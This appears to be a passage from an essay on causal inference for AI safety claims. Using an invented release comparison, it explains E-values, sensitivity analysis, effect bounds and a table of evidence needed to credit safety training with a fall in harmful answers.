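The evaluation used 33 observational studies from a benchmark, with a precise and a vague version of each question, and compared the system with a single script written by Claude Opus 4.6. The system did not consistently get closer to the benchmark's estimates. It never produced a confidence interval on the wrong side of zero, while the script did so once. One error is too few to distinguish them, and the system more often gave no interval, so it had fewer chances to make such an error. Its main advantage was that it often reported a failed check or switched to non-causal wording where ordinary generated code would have returned an estimate without warning.

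A developer can test its usual checks on simulated harm rates in which a new base model, not the training, lowers harm by 3 points on every topic, and count how often the checks catch this. It should also count false alarms. If five independent checks each give a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one will fail in 23% of cases even when every assumption holds. A single marginal failure is therefore a reason to investigate further but not enough to abandon the claim.

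### How strong would another change have to be?

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

Suppose the training did nothing and a new filter explains the whole fall. Answers that do not pass through the filter are harmful y times as often as answers that do. None of Release A's answers pass through it, and one in x of Release B's still escape it. The ratio of A's harm rate to B's is then:

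y / (y/x + 1 − 1/x) = xy / (x + y − 1)

This bounding formula gives the largest ratio that any confounder with those two strengths can produce. Epidemiologists often summarise it with a single number, the E-value, by assuming that x and y are equal and finding how large they must be to produce the observed ratio R:

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

Release B's harm rate is 5/12 of Release A's. Because the mitigation is meant to lower the rate, the analyst inverts this ratio to get 2.4. The E-value is 2.4 + √(2.4 × 1.4), or about 4.2.

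Escaping the filter could explain away the fall in harm only if it were 4.2 times as common in Release A as in Release B and also made harm 4.2 times as likely. In studies of patients, a confounder that strong on both counts would be unusual, because a habit such as smoking occurs in both treated and untreated groups.

Changes between releases are different. A filter that ships with Release B normally covers all of its answers and none of Release A's, so x has no upper limit. An x of 4.2 would mean that about 24% of Release B's answers escape the filter. As x grows, the formula approaches y, and the filter has to cut harm only 2.4-fold, or by 58%, to explain the whole fall. The same is true of a new base model, a new system prompt or anything else that exists only in the new release.

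A 2.4-fold cut is a plausible assumption. Anthropic's improved browser safeguards cut attack success for Claude Opus 4.5 more than fivefold with no change of model. Several changes could also produce the cut together. The developer's inventory lists nine kinds of change besides the safety training. If the effects multiply, two changes that each cut harm 1.55-fold would explain the whole fall, and so would nine that each cut it by about 9%.

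With sampling error included, even weaker confounding could explain the result. With 200 answers from each release, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 4.9, and the E-value for the lower limit is only 1.6. If another change present only in Release B cut harm by just 15%, that would be enough to bring the lower limit down to 1, and the data would no longer rule out that the training had no effect.

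The E-value of 4.2 is calculated correctly, but it is a poor guide for comparing releases. A developer making that comparison should report the 2.4 and explain why it thinks the other changes had a smaller combined effect.

### Bounds on the effect

The developer can also report every effect that its assumptions allow, instead of picking one value for the missing harm rate, Y_B(0). The training's effect is 5 − Y_B(0), so a range for Y_B(0) gives a range for the effect.

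| Assumption about the other changes | Release B's harm rate without the training | Effect of the training in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −95 to +5 |
| They did not raise harm | 0% to 12% | −7 to +5 |
| They cut overall harm by at most a third and raised it by at most a fifth, like the last four upgrades | 8% to 14.4% | −9.4 to −3 |

Without any assumptions, the range of possible effects is always 100 percentage points wide, because a harm rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The range includes zero no matter how many prompts the developer tests.

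Assuming that the other changes did not raise harm rules out most of the range of possible effects. But it sets only an upper limit on the credit the developer can claim, so the intervention may still have had no effect. The assumption would also be false if a more capable base model raised harm.

The third range excludes zero, so the developer could say that the training lowered harm by at least 3 points. That claim depends on whether the upgrade to Release B resembled the four before it. If B also brought a new architecture or a stricter filter, those smaller upgrades are a poor guide to how much this one changed harm. All three ranges ignore sampling error in the 12% and 5% figures, so the developer has to widen them.

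### A record for the claim

Three wordings cover most of what a developer might want to say about a mitigation.

The claim "Harm fell after we added the training" requires sound measurement of harm and evidence that the fall came after the training. It does not mean that the training caused the fall, though many readers will infer that it did.

A developer who writes that "the fall is consistent with an effect of the training" should have run tests that could have counted against the claim, and should name the rival explanations those tests did not rule out. Finding no contradiction is not enough, because almost any fall is consistent with almost any mitigation.

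To claim that the training caused the fall, a developer needs either an experiment that isolates the training, or observational evidence with assumptions it can defend and a range of estimated effects that excludes zero. Moneta and Russo would also ask for evidence of a mechanism, because they think neither a mechanism nor a difference in outcomes is enough alone. That standard is reasonable for a claim about real use, but stricter than necessary for a claim about a test score when the developer has removed the training and seen the harm return.

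The developer can keep the whole argument on one page. It should write down the estimand, the tests and what would count as a failure before it sees any results. In the invented case, the outcome is the share of answers that contain usable instructions for a serious crime. The developer measures it in the launch versions of the model on 2,000 fixed prompts, half about weapons and half about fraud. The estimand is the difference in that share, in percentage points, between Release B with the new weapons training and Release B without it.

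| Assumption | Evidence | Test | Result | Strongest wording so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measurement is sound | Same prompts, settings and judge; human labels for answers from each release | Correct both rates for the judge's errors | Still 12% and 5% | "B scored lower than A" |
| The training came first | Dated training log | Compare its dates with those of the first lower scores | Training came first | "fell after" |
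| The training is one well-defined thing (consistency) | List of the examples used | Check that every trained copy had the same dataset | It did | "fell after" |
| Nothing else lowered harm between A and B | Change log, which lists a new base model | Fraud as a negative control | Failed: 8% to 5% | "fell after" |
| The other changes were no stronger than in past upgrades | Harm rates for the last four upgrades | Bounds | −9.4 to −3 points | "consistent with" |
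| Copies exist with and without the training (positivity), and none affects another (no interference) | Three separately trained branches of each kind | Count the branches and check that they share no data after the split | Passed | "consistent with" |
| The branches differ only in the training | Same checkpoint, with a placebo dataset of equal size | Remove the training | 9% without it, 5% with it | "caused by", for 4 points on this test |
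| The model also behaves better outside the test | None yet | New private prompts; the same test with awareness suppressed | Not run | "consistent with", for harm to users |

Although the bounds exclude zero, they support only the claim that the fall in harm is "consistent with" an effect of the intervention, because the change log lists a new base model and the developer cannot show that the earlier upgrades included anything comparable.

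Without the branches, the developer could report only that harmful answers fell from 12% to 5% after it added the training, and that the training, the new base model or both could explain the fall. With the branches, it can say that the training caused about 4 points of the 7-point fall on this test, but not yet that the training made users safer. If harm rates vary between training runs by the 1.5 points assumed earlier, the 95% interval for the 4-point effect runs from about 1 to 7 points.
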